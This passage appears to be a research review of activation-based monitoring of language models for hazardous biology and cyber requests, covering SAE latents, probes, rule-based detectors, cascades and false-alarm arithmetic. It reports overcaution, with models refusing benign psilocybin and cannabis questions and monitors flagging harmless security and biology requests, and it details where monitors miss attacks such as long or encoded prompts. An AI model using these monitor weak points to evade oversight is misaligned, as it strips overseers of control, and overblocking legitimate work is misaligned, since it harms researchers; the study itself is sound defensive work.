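DeLeeuw suggests that the refusal latents may detect biology rather than refusal. Assuming that the software counted correctly, the latents were active in nearly every answer at all three levels, so they distinguished neither refusal from compliance nor hazard from ordinary biology. The fall from 82 to 33 doesn't show that they are less active on hazardous prompts, because the count covers only prompts that the model answered, and the model answered fewer of the hazardous ones. However, all 300 prompts concerned biology, so the latents might be just as active on cookery or tax law.

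The hazard latents did little better. They were active in 58% of refusals of hazardous prompts (39 of 67) but 79% of refusals of dual-use prompts (19 of 24). A monitor built on them would have wrongly ranked dual-use prompts above hazardous ones, at least among refusals.

DeLeeuw also asked about psilocybin, the active compound in some hallucinogenic mushrooms. It is in the most restricted class of drugs under US federal law but has low biological toxicity. Gemma 2 2B refused 25% of questions about growing the mushrooms in one run and 50% in another, but none of the hazard-adjacent biology prompts. This suggests that the model's refusals follow legality or social taboo more closely than biological danger.

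The evidence for this is thin. Each percentage comes from three or four questions, so 25% is a single refusal. The biology prompts in that comparison described a category of hazard instead of asking a full question, and the same model refused 67% of the fully written hazardous prompts in the table. Legality doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the model refused no questions about growing cannabis, which was in the same legal class. The pattern also isn't general, since Llama 3.2 1B answered every psilocybin question and refused 91% of the hazard-adjacent prompts.

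The findings about latents have further limits. DeLeeuw built the project in one weekend, used only small models, and chose latents by the statistical difference in their activity between high-risk and low-risk prompts. Many of these latents responded to general technical or governance vocabulary. The project's main score, which measures how far a response diverges from the latents active during it, rose with hazard when DeLeeuw calibrated and tested it on the same 75 prompts, but fell with hazard after calibration on differently phrased prompts. The results are a good reason to check what a "refusal" latent responds to, but they don't establish what category Gemma uses.

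A refusal also doesn't mean that dangerous content is absent from the activations. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen1.5, an older open model, at each of three sizes. One version received only safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers before the same safety training. Both versions complied with fewer than 1% of harmful test requests.

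The researchers translated activations from the middle and later layers into lists of the 20 words that the activations most strongly suggested. Another model classified the words, separating those that named a harmful goal or a means of reaching it from those about recognising a danger or preventing harm. In one case, "phishing" appeared in the list while a model refused a request. Across the eight hazard types, the versions with harmful training averaged slightly more words for harmful goals and means. The largest difference was about 0.11 words per list, in the four-billion-parameter model. After 200 new harmful examples, the version of that model with harmful training complied with 45% of the test requests, compared with 33% for the version with only safety training.

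DANGERLENS shows that two models with nearly identical refusals can differ internally. It is weaker evidence about which categories the models have, because the researchers took the eight hazard types, none of which was biology, from existing benchmarks before looking at any activations. The difference between the versions also reversed for cyber abuse and identity-based abuse in the largest model. Since the method only reads activations, a word it finds there, such as "phishing", may have had no effect on the model's answer.

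### Distance between topics

Another way to look for a category is to measure how close together its texts lie in activation space. In September 2026, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee compared three pairs of topics in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* They divided the average distance between sentences on different topics by the average distance between sentences on the same topic. A ratio of 1 means the two topics are not separated.

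| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as a distinction becomes less clear to people. The hate speech result fits this, but BERT, an older Google model, separated the two computer science subfields from each other slightly more than it separated computer science from Shakespeare. All the tweets were about the 2020 US election, while the academic sentences varied in subject and vocabulary, so the low ratio for hate speech may come partly from shared vocabulary. Shared vocabulary would also affect how well a model separates pathogen enhancement from vaccine research.

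A probe can still tell two topics apart when the ratio is near 1. Suppose activations have 1,000 entries, each with random variation of standard deviation 1, and the two topics' averages differ by 10 in just one entry. The average straight-line distance is about 44.7 within a topic and 45.8 between topics, a ratio of 1.02, but a probe using that one entry would almost never make a mistake. Ponde and colleagues accept that poor separation doesn't rule out classification. They used 100 sentences per topic and examined only the final layer, so earlier layers could also separate the topics more clearly.

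### Atomic features and policy categories

Even if Peng and colleagues are right that a model has a fixed set of atomic features, pathogen enhancement need not be one of them. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith points out that a network could work entirely by combining such atoms even if not many of them matched concepts that people understand. In a later review of the post, Smith wished the title had said that the hypothesis "is wrong", but distinguished it from the weaker claim that atoms are the model's main internal format.

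A match is also unlikely because there are far more possible categories than features. With 20 atomic features, people can define about a million categories by requiring some set of the features to be present together, and only 20 of those categories correspond to a single feature. Training could still favour a feature for an important combination, but a government chooses its definition for legal and practical reasons. Because OpenAI's high-risk category and the American definition cover different cases, a single feature could match at most one of them exactly.

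### Facts outside the text

A model computes its activations from the text it receives, so if two people send the same text in the same context, any probe must give both the same score. Suppose 100 people ask for help with an identical grant application on how a virus escapes immunity, and five of them intend harm. A monitor must either flag all 100, for a precision of 5%, or flag none, for a recall of zero. A larger dictionary or a better probe can't distinguish the five from the other 95.

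Hewitt and Liang note that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the text. The task still has to depend on the text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports finding stable directions for harmful intent with only 100 labelled examples per class, but a probe can detect intent only as far as the wording reveals it. The paper also raises the question of whether such a probe finds a real feature or a direction that depends on how researchers extracted it.

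A probe can fail even when the text contains all the facts needed to identify the domain. The overseer may have chosen the wrong layer or used too few examples, or the model may be too weak to distinguish the cases. A more direct test of whether the text lacks necessary facts is to have experts label the same texts twice, first from the text alone and then with the account history and institution. If the extra facts change many of the labels, no probe on the text alone can reproduce the second set.

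The overseer could then add those facts to the model's input and retrain the probe. This can make the category decodable, as long as the facts come from a source the user doesn't control. If the user supplies them, the probe can detect only what the user claims.

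## Detecting a domain that no single latent tracks

An overseer can detect pathogen enhancement without a matching latent if the activations contain enough information to pick out the relevant texts, even if the model doesn't use that information. The overseer can train a probe on the raw activations, train a classifier over many latents, or write rules that combine separate detectors for simpler elements, such as a pathogen and an act of alteration.

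### Probes on raw activations

Developers use probes in production mainly because they add almost no computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, and a linear probe that reads $d$ numbers from each of $L$ layers adds only about $2Ld$ operations per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is about 377,000 operations for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model. A separate monitor model with four billion parameters would take about 8 billion. In other work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

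Training a probe for live use is harder than training one on finished texts, because people label whole conversations and the monitor has to score each token as it arrives. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless questions about viruses, and one goes on to a dangerous request. Their labels differ, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error by

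$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly high scores dominate. A token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. Averaging over 16 tokens also keeps a single odd word from raising an alarm.

Long texts cause a different problem, because a few dangerous sentences barely change a score averaged over hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in long ones. The probe they selected uses the highest weighted average over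 any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, however, since a longer text offers more chances for a stray high score. One design that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of long, ordinary prompts. An overseer looking for one page on pathogen enhancement in a long grant application would face the same trade-off.

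Labelling short passages instead of whole sessions helps a probe detect harmful requests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe at the AI developer Reflection AI. They split long agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on these labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while the same design trained with one label per session scored 0.64. Session labels were slightly better only for deciding whether a session contained any harm.

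The final Reflection probe was still improving at about a million labelled chunks. An overseer is unlikely to have nearly that many examples for pathogen enhancement. Alfano and colleagues leave biological weapons to future work, which they say will need its own training data, policies and tests.

A probe's alarms also come without explanations, because its weights are just a long list of numbers. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes a probe that flagged a harmless remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit. An overseer can guess that the word "emergency" triggered that alarm, but most shortcuts of this kind are harder to guess.

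### A classifier over many latents

A classifier over latents is also a weighted sum, but each of its inputs has a description that a person can read. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, built such classifiers at Anthropic in 2024 to separate harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. In their most successful version, they took the highest activity of each latent over all the tokens in a prompt, a step called max-pooling, and computed

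$$s = b + \sum_i w_i \max_t f_i(t)$$

where $f_i(t)$ is the activity of latent $i$ at token $t$. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, so an overseer can list the latents that matter. Using many latents should also reduce the harm from absorption, because the classifier can give weight to both the broad latent and the absorbing one.

The researchers read the middle layer of two models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. For Sonnet, they used an SAE with one million latents. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, tested them on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set, and compared the results with classifiers trained on raw activations.

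They also gave the SAEs extra biology text to get more precise latents for the subject. This improved the classifier on every test set except the human-written one.

On ordinary synthetic prompts, classifiers over latents did about as well as classifiers over raw activations or slightly better. Their clearest advantage came on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where the AUROC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations. This means a harmful prompt ranked below a harmless one in about 4% of random pairs with latents, compared with 10% with raw activations. In one example, a biology student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier labelled the question differently depending on whether it used standard spelling or text-message shorthand, while the classifier over latents correctly labelled both versions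 harmless.

The advantage disappeared on prompts written by people. For Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better. In the smaller model, using only the last token worked better than max-pooling. The researchers weren't sure why, but they note that max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which makes it easier to fit quirks of the synthetic data. Real users write their own prompts, so the results on human-written prompts are the most relevant for an overseer. Bricken and colleagues suggest using raw activations when accuracy matters more than being able to inspect the classifier.

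Even so, inspection showed that the classifier was unreliable because it had learned a pattern in its training data that had nothing to do with danger. One latent with a large negative weight, which the classifier treated as evidence that a prompt was harmless, fired on instructions for formatting academic work, such as word counts and headings. It was active on 10 to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones. Removing the latent and retraining lowered the scores on most of the synthetic sets but made no difference on the human-written prompts, so the synthetic sets probably shared this pattern. An overseer who tested only on synthetic prompts would have concluded that the latent was useful.

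Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which sort prompts with a short series of yes-or-no questions. A simplified tree used just three latents: one for dangerous or contagious pathogens, one for dispersal through the air, and one for keeping a pathogen viable. None of them is a latent for bioweapons, but together they approximate the domain, and it is easy to see why the tree flagged a prompt. However, the trees were less accurate than the weighted sums. The same three latents would detect pathogen enhancement poorly, because none of them concerns altering an organism.

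The latents also don't contain everything that identifies the domain. In cases where the classifier using latents had done worse than the one using raw activations, it did as well once it was also given a prediction based on the SAE's residual, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Surprisingly, a classifier that used only the residual did about as well as the others. The researchers suggest that the sparsity penalty makes latents less active than they should be, which leaves a trace of every latent's direction in the residual.

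Training a dictionary on a narrow domain requires enough examples from that domain. DeLeeuw trained three small SAEs on biology text, with an extra loss term that rewards separating hazardous from benign material. The separation held in one SAE, which had about 222 hazard-related samples. It failed in the other two, although both reconstructed activations well. DeLeeuw attributes one of these failures to having only 22 prompts. A biology dictionary with low reconstruction error may therefore still fail to distinguish pathogen enhancement from vaccine research.

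### Rules over simpler elements

Both kinds of classifier infer the domain's definition from labelled examples, so an overseer can't write the definition directly, and changing it requires new labels and new training. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains detectors for simple elements and uses written rules to combine them, an approach borrowed from computer security, where organisations share rules for spotting threats.

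They chose 23 elements, including making a threat, creating content, taxation and ethnic identity. For each one, they generated a few hundred short example texts with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They then asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations. They trained a small network to recognise all 23 elements from these activations, token by token. The rules join elements with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the rule for tax scams fires when a conversation involves both a threat and taxation, so ordinary tax advice doesn't set it off.

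Rozenfeld and colleagues tested rules for nine kinds of misuse, none of them biological. For each kind, they had 100 violating conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. They compared the rules with a classifier that learned each category as a whole from the same model's activations:

| | Rules over elements | One label per category |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
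| Average balanced accuracy | 96% | 92% |
| Average false-positive rate | under 1% | 7% |
| Highest false-positive rate | 2% | 35% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the monitor does not flag. The largest difference was for phishing, where the whole-category classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and the rule flagged almost none. Rules built from English examples worked about as well on four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin.

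This approach suits definitions that consist of several parts. In simplified form, an overseer could write the American definition of dangerous research and OpenAI's high-risk category as

$$\text{US policy} = (\text{organism} \lor \text{toxin}) \land \text{experiment} \land \text{listed outcome}$$

$$\text{OpenAI} = \text{organism} \land (\text{altering} \lor \text{growing}) \land \text{detailed help}$$

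where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". With detectors for all seven elements, the overseer could switch between the definitions by editing a line. When a rule raised a false alarm, the overseer could see which element had fired wrongly and on which words.

Some elements would be much harder to detect than others. A detector for organisms should be easy to train, but people often disagree about whether a text gives actionable steps, so a detector for "detailed help" would learn from inconsistent labels. Each additional required element also lowers recall, as in the earlier grid of organisms and activities.

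The test conversations may also have been too easy, because GPT-4.1 generated both them and the training examples. The rules flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one outside collection and 0.8% from another. The 8.8% is much higher than the rate on the harmless conversations that the researchers had designed to be difficult. One likely reason is that the rules usually covered a whole conversation, so two elements could satisfy a rule even if they came up in unrelated parts of it. A long discussion that mentioned a virus early on and crop breeding later could look like pathogen enhancement. A shorter window would prevent this, but it would miss a plan spread over many messages.

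### Whether sparse autoencoders help

In larger comparisons, simpler methods have matched or beaten SAEs at detecting categories that people define in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues review two of these comparisons in *Position* (2026). In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an SAE's latents did not outperform those trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that several simpler methods did better than an SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. In response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

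An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain any information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. They could still help by presenting the information in a more convenient form. According to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, for example, SAE-based probes do better than raw-activation probes when little computing power is available at the time of use. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text, whereas in the bioweapons study latents came out ahead because they were max-pooled over the whole prompt. But that lead didn't extend to human-written prompts, so an overseer who already has a definition and enough labelled examples should start with a probe on raw activations.

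Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative evidence but argue that it concerns the wrong task. In the tests that SAEs failed, researchers named a concept and used the SAE to find it. SAEs do better when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines can train an SAE on a collection of headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and read their descriptions. One description might be "surprise", a familiar idea that the researcher didn't have to think of beforehand.

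An unreliable latent can still be useful as a source of ideas. Once its description has suggested an idea, people can label the texts directly without using the latent. If a "surprise" latent misses half the surprising headlines, the labels will correct for that, but an alarm based on the latent would keep missing half of them.

### Revising the taxonomy

An overseer's definition of a domain can be incomplete, and an SAE could help to find what it leaves out. The method for headlines suggests a procedure:

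1. Collect texts that the current definition excludes, and have experts mark the ones that worry them.
2. Find the latents whose activity best predicts the experts' marks.
3. Describe what those latents respond to.
4. Have people label a new set of texts for each described subject, and check whether the subject still predicts the experts' concern.

Suppose an overseer has copied the American definition, which leaves out most purely computational research. Experts mark 200 of the excluded texts as worrying. One latent fires on 70 of those 200 but on only 40 of 2,000 other texts, and its description is "protein design software". If the pattern holds on new texts, the overseer has found a missing category and can add computational design to the taxonomy, then train an ordinary probe to detect it.

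The same procedure works on false alarms. An overseer could compare harmless texts that the monitor flags with those it doesn't, and find that many of the flagged ones concern, say, food safety, which would show where the rules need an exception. The formatting latent in the bioweapons study was a similar discovery, since nobody had set out to look for academic formatting.

The last step of the procedure is essential because, with 16,384 latents and a 5% significance threshold, about 800 would appear to predict the experts' marks by chance alone. The search can find only subjects that the SAE has a latent for, so it is more likely to reveal a missing group of common texts than a rare kind of dangerous work.

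### Error rates on harmless requests

Developers often use a probe as the first stage of a cascade, an arrangement like OpenAI's two-stage monitoring of GPT-5. Anthropic's version passes suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more compute, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. An earlier system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

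Google DeepMind's cascade uses a probe for clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The published rates differ widely depending on what kind of harmless material the monitor sees:

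| Source | Harmless material | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Longer conversations that resemble attacks | 11.5% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Real coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Security requests | 5.7% |

Both probes flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding. The Reflection probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks at the same setting, but only 79% of the harmful requests in the test that included security requests. Better monitors may not solve the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the security questions that resemble attacks, twice as many as Google's probe did.

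All the rates in the table concern computer security, and there is no comparable figure for benign biology. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, but not how much more often. As a rough indication, even after the August revision of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic does not recommend its Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, because so many dual-use queries still go to a less capable model. Those transfers result from Anthropic's policy as well as its classifier's mistakes, so their frequency is not an error rate.

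### What rarity does to precision

Even a very low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when the domain is rare. If a share $\pi$ of requests belongs to the domain, and the monitor has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose one request in 100,000 concerns pathogen enhancement, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among 10 million requests, 100 are relevant and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 unrelated ones, so its precision is about 1%. Even with perfect recall, precision would still be about 1%. The overseer would have to cut the false-positive rate about a hundredfold to make half the alarms correct.

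The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct. The one-in-100,000 figure is only an illustration, because the frequency of dangerous requests is unknown.

An average rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose 0.5% of all requests are harmless biology requests that resemble the domain, and the monitor makes mistakes only on these. An overall false-positive rate of 0.1% then means that it flags one in five of them. The monitor would often flag vaccine researchers' harmless requests, even though most users would never notice it.

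Google's figures show why these borderline cases matter more as monitoring improves. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmless but resembles the domain, and the rest is ordinary. Google's probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed about 8.6% of attacks in short prompts. If their errors were independent, and one request in 100,000 belonged to the domain, the results would be:

| Alarm when | Ordinary requests flagged | Borderline requests flagged | Borderline share of false alarms | Precision |
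|---|---|---|---|---|
| the probe fires | 0.7% | 6.7% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Flash fires | 0.3% | 14.1% | 32% | 0.2% |
| both fire | 0.002% | 0.9% | 82% | 7% |

Requiring both monitors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms on ordinary requests, because two different monitors seldom make the same mistake about a routine coding question. It removes fewer of the false alarms on borderline requests. In practice, borderline requests would probably make up more than 82% of the remaining false alarms, since a question that closely resembles an attack is likely to mislead both monitors.

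With 10 million requests a day, the combined monitor would raise about 1,240 alarms, of which 84 would be correct and about 945 would be harmless borderline cases. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would need about 206 hours a day to review them. Halving the false-positive rate on borderline requests would save 79 of those hours, while halving it on ordinary requests would save 17.
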